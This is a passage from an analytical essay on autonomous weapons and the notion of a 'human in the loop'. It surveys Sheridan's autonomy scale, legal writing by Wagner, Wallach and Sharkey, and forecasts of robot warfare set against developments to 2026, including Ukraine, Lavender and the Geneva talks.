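| Observe | Constantly, to steer the camera | Good sensors, which work at night and through cloud | None; it does not choose what to film |
| Orient | Constantly, to interpret the pictures | Poor; it cannot tell that it is following the wrong lorry | None |
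| Decide | Seldom for flying a programmed route, always for firing | Poor; if the link fails, it circles and waits | Very low |
| Act | Once for each launch, and to keep the target marked | The missile follows a laser spot but cannot recognise a mistake | None; the missile cannot choose another target |

When a Predator flies a programmed route, its crew does little of the steering but has full control of the shooting. It is therefore correct to call the Predator a robot that flies itself, which refers to the steering loop, and also a remote-controlled weapon, which refers to the shooting loop.

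The steps also show a change that the labels "in", "on" and "out" don't cover. The designers of the next generation of the Reaper expected it to recognise and categorise people and objects, and even to interpret footprints, which would hand over part of the "orient" step to the machine. The crew would still fire every missile, and so would still be in the loop, but they would be acting on a computer's description of what was below, like Sparrow's pilot, who fires at a false icon on his screen. This is Marra and McNeil's best argument for abandoning the simple labels, because an army could keep its promise that a person will always decide when to fire, while people lost most of the judgement that leads up to that decision.

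They used a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan for the "decide" step. At level 1 the human does everything. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and tells the human afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it ignores the human completely.

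Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to one on the loop. At level 7 the human is out of the loop and has no power to stop an attack, although the computer always reports what it has done.

Marra and McNeil suggested that a law might forbid any weapon from firing above level 5 on Sheridan's scale, even if it were technically able to. This would be much more precise than a promise to keep humans in the loop. But it would still let a soldier approve a single suggestion by pressing a button when a light comes on, which Asaro did not count as a human decision. The scale measures who makes the final decision, but not how much that person knows or how long they have to think.

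Such a rule would not limit assertiveness either. Suppose a drone recommends an attack only when its software calculates at least 90 per cent certainty about the target, but lowers the threshold to 80 per cent when it is about to return without having found anything. The operator sees the same request for approval in both cases. Although still in the loop, the operator cannot tell that the standard has changed unless the screen also shows the level of certainty.

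They also suggested ways to regulate particular steps. A law could require a drone to observe for longer, or with more kinds of sensor, if someone's height, gait or voice suggested that children might be present. Lawmakers who cared most about accuracy could require a high level of certainty before any attack. Those who cared most about accountability could require a person to approve each shot, or could let the machine kill as long as a commander answered for its mistakes. The last option fits Mariner's view that responsibility stays with people, but it violates the Berlin principle.

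Marra and McNeil conceded that Boyd's steps overlap in time and that lawmakers might not be able to regulate each one separately. For example, a drone that categorises people as it films them is observing and orienting at once. Their questions are still useful, even if they could not be the basis for a treaty, because people can ask an official who promises a human in the loop which task and which step the promise covers.

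### The loop in legal writing

In his 2011 article "Taking Humans Out of the Loop", Markus Wagner, a law professor at the University of Miami, discussed the consequences for international humanitarian law. In *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2012), he divided weapons into remotely operated, automated and autonomous ones, and wrote that the first two kinds have a human operator in the loop.

His automated weapons include the V-1 and V-2, which Germany fired at Britain in the Second World War, and modern sentry guns that detect a threat and fire by themselves. He explained that people feed data into these weapons beforehand but take no part once the weapons are operating. His loop therefore includes preparing the weapon. If being in the loop instead means approving each use of force, an unsupervised sentry gun has no human in the loop. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether a human was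 in the loop even if they agreed about how the gun works.

Wagner counted a weapon as autonomous if it identified and attacked targets without being programmed to attack a specific object. This definition is close to the question of who judged the particular target, but his sentry guns fit it badly, because nobody has programmed them to shoot a specific person either. He recognised that the cues that trigger such guns raised legal concerns. He concluded that distinction and proportionality would make fully autonomous weapons lawful so rarely that they would be useless.

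The abstract of Wagner's later article, *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law* (2014), uses "out of the loop" for weapons that do not rely on direct human input at the operational level. This is closer to the usual meaning because it leaves out what people did before the mission. In a note to *Beyond the Drone Debate* (2012), Wagner observed that an autonomous weapon could run by remote control or automatically, depending on the circumstances. The classification then applies to the mission rather than the machine, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prohibit a type of weapon.

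Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen built their proposal around this difficulty. Their paper "Framing Robot Arms Control" appeared in a special journal issue that ICRAC's founders edited in 2013. It grew out of an idea that Wallach had on 18 February 2012 while waiting for a flight in Washington, according to *Killer robots are coming next* (2015), Salon's extract from his book *A Dangerous Master*. He wrote there that the difference between a weapon that needs a human and one that does not may be only a switch or a few lines of code, so he expected little from inspections.

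Wallach and Allen's proposed first step, a US presidential order, was therefore a rule about conduct. Altmann and colleagues report that Wallach and Allen's paper included several versions of the order, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Other countries might follow, and the principle might in time become part of international humanitarian law. Altmann and colleagues also note that Wallach and Allen admitted the proposal was centred on the United States and might not stop the weapons.

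In the version Wallach published in January 2013, the order would declare deliberate attacks by fully autonomous weapons a violation of the law of war, and a responsible human would "always be in the loop for any offensive strike that harms a human". He wanted states to treat killing by machine as evil in itself, as they treat rape and biological weapons. Such a rule can do some good without inspections, since governments usually avoid being openly associated with such acts. It is much weaker against secret violations, as Wallach acknowledged when he mentioned Syria's use of chemical weapons.

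Ships could keep their Phalanx guns because of the word "offensive". But Wallach himself remarked that a weapon often becomes offensive just by pointing in another direction. He also put off deciding when a robot is an extension of human will and when it is beyond direct human control. Mariner and ICRAC disagreed on that question, since she thought a programmed weapon was always under human control.

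Wallach would not have accepted a human on the loop as a substitute. According to Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race* (2014), he thought people were unlikely to keep up with an autonomous robot's computing speed, so a veto would often come too late. In 2015 he wrote that his order had been "largely ignored".

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch repeated ICRAC's demand for a ban and its worries about civilians, accountability and wars that are easier to start, but not its proposed limits on remotely controlled aircraft. It brought back the term "loop", which the Berlin signatories had not mentioned. It kept guns like the Phalanx out of the ban by classing them as automatic, whereas the Berlin signatories had suggested exceptions. It also went further than ICRAC in describing the machine as an agent, calling the robot "the actor that actually committed the crime", the kind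 of language Mariner had objected to.

Lawyers who rejected the ban used the same vocabulary, so by 2013 the phrase "out of the loop" no longer showed which side a writer was on. Michael Schmitt (2013), in a reply to Human Rights Watch, cited Wagner's article among works on whether the weapons were legal. He also wrote *Out of the loop* (2013) with Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army officer.

### Judgement and control instead of loops

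Some recent writers have stopped using the term "loop". DiNapoli, the army lawyer who wanted to drop the phrase in 2026, had much the same complaint as Marra and McNeil. Bell (2025) discusses governing autonomous weapons in terms of "meaningful human control" in *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College. Definitions vary, but they usually require an operator who knows enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to make a conscious decision, and a weapon that behaves predictably.

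The newer expression, "meaningful human control", better describes what people wanted from the human in the loop, but it is no easier to measure because "meaningful" doesn't specify how much knowledge and time are enough. Wallach went further in a 2023 speech reported in Carnegie Council's *Is Humanity Risking Disaster?* (2023), saying that meaningful human control of autonomous weapons "appears impossible". If an autonomous weapon is one that needs no further human action, people have to exercise any control before the attack, when they know least about the target.

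The three older labels have survived in reference works, with the same problems. Reitinger's encyclopedia entry, *Warfare*, uses them and notes that people dispute the boundary between "on" and "out". Its example of a human on the loop is a self-aiming rifle that chooses when to fire at a target a person has selected. Others would say that the person is in the loop, since the rifle cannot fire unless someone picks the target.

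The definition of an autonomous weapon is also disputed. Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that critics define these weapons too broadly and misunderstand the legal duty of distinction. Wood says the duty binds combatants. If so, a person might lawfully use a weapon that cannot recognise civilians in a place where there are none, such as open sea. This weakens Mariner's objection to giving machines targeting powers anywhere. The argument is much weaker in a town, where the commander cannot know who will walk into the weapon's path.

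ICRAC had adopted "meaningful human control" by November 2013. Its current position is clearest in Asaro's (2025) *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, a speech to a United Nations meeting on 13 May 2025 that never uses the word "loop". Speaking for ICRAC, Asaro said that a moral agent who understands the value of human life must make any decision to end one. Computers can only represent such values as numbers, which he considered arbitrary. He thought that training an algorithm to learn the values from data would be worse, because people would not even have chosen them.

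In the speech, ICRAC accepts more autonomy than the Berlin Statement did. Following an approach from the International Committee of the Red Cross, it would let regulated weapons select targets by themselves if humans can safely supervise the weapons and the targets are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations. It would not let them select people, or civilian objects that an enemy is using for military purposes. The exceptions suggested in Berlin were for customary automation and for immediate threats to life, and a drone that hunts tanks on its own would fit neither.

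ICRAC has thus moved towards the proposal to let machines target machines, which Sharkey criticised because people are usually inside or beside the machines. Asaro answers that aiming at a person is morally different from aiming at a tank while accepting that its crew may die. The difference is real, and soldiers have long relied on it. But he also said that any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition" taken arbitrarily. If the drone alone chose to attack the tank, the crew's lives would seem to be taken arbitrarily too. ICRAC could avoid the inconsistency by requiring the supervisor to judge each attack on a tank, but then the weapon would no longer be targeting autonomously in any important sense.

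Asaro's view of what "decide" means was closer to Mariner's than ICRAC's had been in 2010. He said that people who design a weapon to target human beings "pre-authorize" the moral judgement to kill them. On this view, people still make the decision, but they make it earlier, which is similar to Mariner's description of human control of such weapons as non-simultaneous. Mariner saw the delay mainly as a source of errors, but Asaro thought it wrong to authorise a killing before anyone has considered the person who will die, even if the weapon makes no mistake.

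## The forecasts of 2009 and the record to 2026

Singer wrote that autonomous armed robots were coming, and Marchant and colleagues were sure that armies would eventually deploy them. Neither named a year, so waiting cannot prove them wrong. Other forecasters of the time named years, most of which have now passed.

### The Joint Forces Command report

In the Wilson Quarterly excerpt, Singer dates the US Joint Forces Command report *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop* to 2005. He writes that it predicted autonomous robots would be the norm on the battlefield within 20 years. The study was already under way in 2003. *Robots on the Battlefield*, a Robotic Nation blog post of 8 August 2003, quotes the command's announcement of the study. A forum user called DAD reposted the announcement in *Battlefield Robots!!* with a web date of 1 August 2003.

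The report is hard to find. A librarian at the U.S. Naval War College (2014) searched the Pentagon's technical archive for it under the number 03-10 but could not find it. The number is further evidence that the report dates from 2003. By 2014 the command had closed and its website no longer worked. One of the fuller copies of the announcement is on TerminatorFiles, a site about the *Terminator* films.

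An error in the copies of the study may explain Singer's date. The opening summary says autonomous robots might become the norm in 2005, while the main text gives 2025. The study was still in progress in 2003, so 2005 can hardly have been the forecast, and 2025 must be right. Counting Singer's 20 years from 2005 also gives 2025.

The announcement was more cautious than Singer's summary. Its forecast was only that robots "might" be the norm "as early as 2025", and those two qualifications make it almost impossible to disprove.

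It also depended on a broad definition of a robot fighter. Gordon Johnson led the study, and Singer quoted his enthusiasm for automatic return fire. In *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article published by AFCEA, an American military electronics association, Johnson called the machines "tactical autonomous combatants". He counted everyone on a battlefield as a combatant, including supply and communications staff, so a vehicle that delivered ammunition by itself would qualify. Johnson did not expect the machines to replace soldiers. He thought armies should use them only if they did the job at least as well as people, kept soldiers out of danger and saved money.

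But he wanted to give the machines broad missions and let them make decisions within rules of engagement that people had programmed. On a combat mission, that could let the machines choose the targets.

Johnson said that such weapons would arrive sooner or later. But he also complained of a "can't do" loop, in which people doubt that a robot is possible, so nobody writes a requirement for it, research stops, and the robot stays impossible. If disbelief can stop a technology, its arrival is not certain. Johnson could reply that some other country would build it anyway, which was why he wanted the United States to be first. His certainty, like Thomas Adams's, was therefore about competition between states. He was also campaigning for a new Pentagon office to coordinate military robots, so he had a reason to make the change sound unavoidable.

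### Robots shaped like soldiers

The survey that Singer dates to 2004 was part of a study of walking robots for DARPA. *Autonomous Intelligent Legged Robots* (2004) is the study's final report, which Robotic Technology Inc., headed by Robert Finkelstein, revised in May 2003 and November 2004. The company's project page, *Humanoid and Legged Robots*, explains that the Pentagon might want a machine with legs and hands because it could climb ladders, open doors and fire existing weapons. Tracked military vehicles can travel over about half the earth's land surface, whereas legged machines could cover nearly all of it.

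On average, the officers in the survey expected humanoid robots to start fighting as infantry in 2025, and the scientists expected it in 2020. Singer does not report how widely the answers varied. The officers based their forecasts on a poor knowledge of what machines already did. They expected air defence, driving or piloting vehicles, and food service to be among the last jobs to go to robots, although machines already did some of the work in all three.

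Finkelstein (2007), in *Military Robotics*, a set of slides, gave more dates from the study:

| Year | What forecasters expected by then | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Satisfactory humanoid technology | Finkelstein's slides |
| 2015 | Humanoids of real military value | Finkelstein's slides |
| 2020 | Humanoids starting to fight as infantry | Scientists' average |
| 2024 | A significant effect on military operations | Finkelstein's slides |
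| 2025 | Humanoids starting to fight as infantry | Officers' average |
| 2025 | Cost and supply needs no greater than a soldier's | Finkelstein's slides |
| 2035 | Humanoids as capable as foot soldiers in most situations | Finkelstein's slides |

Finkelstein made some of these dates conditional on adequate funding and a well-focused programme. He also proposed tests that a two-legged robot might pass within five years, such as running 100 metres in 15 seconds and getting up within five seconds of a fall.

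Other experts were much less optimistic. Magnuson reports in *Humanoid soldiers* that some roboticists at an army science conference around the same time expected humanoids to work beside people "sometime in the next 90 years". In Scientific American's *The Clumsy Quest to Perfect the Walking Robot*, the roboticist Jerry Pratt reassured readers who feared a robot uprising that walking "is hard".

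The sceptics were right about the 2020s. In March 2026, the US Army was still running a prize competition for humanoid robots, with the finals due that autumn. *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026) describes one entrant's work on a subsystem for moving through complex terrain. An army still holding such a competition does not have humanoid infantry, so the 2020 and 2025 forecasts failed, at least for the American forces they were about. The 2035 forecast could still come true.

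These forecasts also had less to do with the decision to kill than Singer's use of them suggests. DARPA's study was about "supervised" robots, and Finkelstein assumed in his slides that a human supervisor would authorise the firing of weapons. If the officers had been right about 2025, the robots could have fought as infantry with a human in the loop for every shot. However, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Robots for No Man’s Land* (2004), Finkelstein thought there would be no people on the battlefield "well before the end of the century".

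### Sharkey's argument that it was avoidable

Noel Sharkey took the title of his 2012 article *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* from a story by Isaac Asimov, and explained that "evitability" means avoidability. He accepted much of what Singer had reported and added that China, Russia, Israel and Britain were following the American plans. But he thought states could still stop this by agreeing to a total ban on developing machines that select and kill people by themselves.

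Sharkey wrote that all armed robots then in use had a person in the loop, but his own article describes a counterexample, the Israeli Harpy. It flies around until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives into the radar if it is not friendly. Sharkey noted that the Harpy could not tell whether the radar was on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. A limited form of autonomous attack was therefore already in service, and a treaty could only have reversed it or stopped it from spreading to other kinds of target.

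He thought that misleading language was an obstacle to a ban. Engineers often name part of a program after what they hope it will do, and readers then assume that it does it. His main example was the guilt model in Arkin's software, which worked by the rule

if V > M, then permitted lethal actions = ∅,

where V is a number that rises each time someone reports a violation, M is a fixed limit, and ∅ means "none". Sharkey compared this to a thermostat that switches off the heating at a set temperature, and suggested calling it a "weapons disabler". If politicians heard that robots could feel guilt, they might expect engineers to solve the moral problem and see no need for a treaty. This is a fair criticism of the name, though not of the device itself.

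Sharkey, too, called robot soldiers science fiction. He thought the competent, humane robot was a myth and that the danger came from armies using an incompetent one. Others drew a more comforting conclusion from the same doubts. Michael Codner, for example, told *New Scientist* in 2009 that the problem was some way off.

Sharkey thought existing law would not be enough to stop the weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But a robot is not a weapon until someone arms it, and by then its developers may have done most of the work. The United States, for example, used the Predator for surveillance before arming it in February 2001. The only international arrangement on drones that Sharkey found was the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement among 34 countries. It restricts exports of drones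 that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, but not their use.

Sharkey also feared what a government would do if it were losing a war. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. He expected governments to use autonomous robots in much less desperate circumstances. Without a ban, he warned, there was a growing danger that "military necessity will dictate that they are used, ready or not".

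That is close to Adams's view that people would be unable to avoid such weapons, but Sharkey thought states could prevent the situation by agreeing beforehand. Without such an agreement, he thought, a state might find it very hard to hold back from autonomous warfare.

He took the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as his models. Some large powers had joined neither, but he reported little substantial use of either weapon since the treaties were made. The war in Ukraine has weakened these examples. Both sides have fired cluster munitions, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the mine treaty.

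### What the weapons were doing by 2026

Uncrewed weapons have become far more important than most of the early doubters expected. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that the war in Ukraine has contradicted early assessments that they were a passing or supplementary capability. They now operate there on land, at sea and in the air. Defense One's *Ukraine isn’t just hurling attack drones; they’re waging real robot warfare* (2025) reports on a study of these operations from the Royal United Services Institute, where Codner had worked.

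Many of these machines are still tele-operated. A photograph from April 2025 in Defense One's article shows a Ukrainian soldier controlling a ground robot armed with a machine gun, much as an American soldier would have controlled SWORDS nearly twenty years earlier. Krishnan had described people leaving first the battlefield and then the decision, and the first change has gone much further than the second.

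Weapons that choose their own targets exist. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones that can strike independently have been used in some conflict zones, but not yet widely. The claim that their use is still limited is fairly credible, because campaigners for a ban have no obvious reason to play it down. But they cannot see inside the software, and an observer who watches a drone hit a lorry cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

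On this evidence, Marchant and colleagues were right that armies would deploy lethal autonomous robots. The Joint Forces Command forecast was right that robots would be common by 2025, but wrong that autonomous ones would be, if "autonomous" means that they choose whom or what to attack. Nobody seems to have collected the figures needed to judge whether it was right about robots that only drive or fly themselves.

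The vulnerable radio link now looks like the most important of the pressures Singer described. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons as reasons for using AI, including in systems that keep tracking a target after losing contact with the operator.

Such a system does not necessarily take the human out of the loop. An operator might pick out an enemy lorry and order a drone to attack it. If jamming cuts the link ten seconds before impact, the drone's software keeps the lorry in the centre of the picture and steers towards it. The human was in the loop because the operator approved this attack, but the operator can no longer stop it if a child runs into the road. If the drone loses the lorry and looks for another, the human is out of the loop because nobody has approved the new target.

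Both sides in Ukraine also avoid jamming by flying some drones on long fibre-optic cables, which keep the operator connected. Finkelstein's 2007 slides had mentioned such cables, and noted that they severely restrict a moving vehicle. The pressure Singer identified was real, but autonomy was only one possible response to it.

Software now also helps choose targets, while people keep the final approval. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to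 verify each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the human check was almost worthless, because confirming that someone is a man does not reveal that the program has marked the wrong man. The army maintains that people still made the decision, and on either account a human was formally in the loop. The case fits Singer's claim that machines would take over the judgement while people kept a veto much better than the Vincennes disaster did. It did not require a robot, since a crewed aircraft could drop the bomb.

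Sharkey's technical forecast was too pessimistic in one respect. In 2012 he thought machines might achieve limited visual discrimination in narrowly constrained circumstances within fifty years. Image-recognition software could distinguish many kinds of vehicle and object far sooner. He also suspected that no computer would ever match a human's ability to use common sense and an understanding of the battlefield to tell civilians from combatants. Nobody has settled that question. He and Arkin bet a pint of beer on it, with a time limit of about twenty-five years that runs out in the mid-2030s.

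### The rules, and the money

In November 2012, the month of the Human Rights Watch report, the Pentagon issued guidelines on autonomous weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they authorised commanders to use more weapons with autonomy in their missions. The guidelines required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, adds that the policy does not regulate research, experiments or prototypes. It also suggests no longer using the term "loop", because it falsely implies continuous human oversight. Singer was right to distrust the promise that a human would always be in the loop, because it never became a general rule for American weapons.

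Spending plans have since grown. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 fiscal year, up from an initial budget of $225 million. That is more than the $52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps. Internal documents showed plans to turn the group into a unified command for drones, aircraft and vessels.

Congress does not have to grant such a request. "Autonomous" is also used broadly here, so the total would include a boat that navigates by itself but waits for permission to fire. The figures are good evidence that the Pentagon wants machines that need fewer people to run them, but not of how many will select their own targets.

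Diplomacy has moved much more slowly. On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva agreed to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The agreement did not settle whether they would be. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had asked the conference to start formal negotiations, but it did not. ABC News quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", while the campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road".

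The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. It works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Sharkey had expected that it would be difficult to get autonomous robots onto the convention's list, and had preferred the example of the mine treaty, which supportive states negotiated outside the convention. The countries that want binding rules could do the same. Their treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, and a government that feared those countries' weapons might be reluctant to give up its own.

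Sharkey's claim that a treaty could prevent autonomous warfare remains untested because states have never adopted one. Their failure does not prove Adams right either, since the governments that blocked binding rules did so by choice. The Geneva agreement gives negotiators until 2028 to produce a text.
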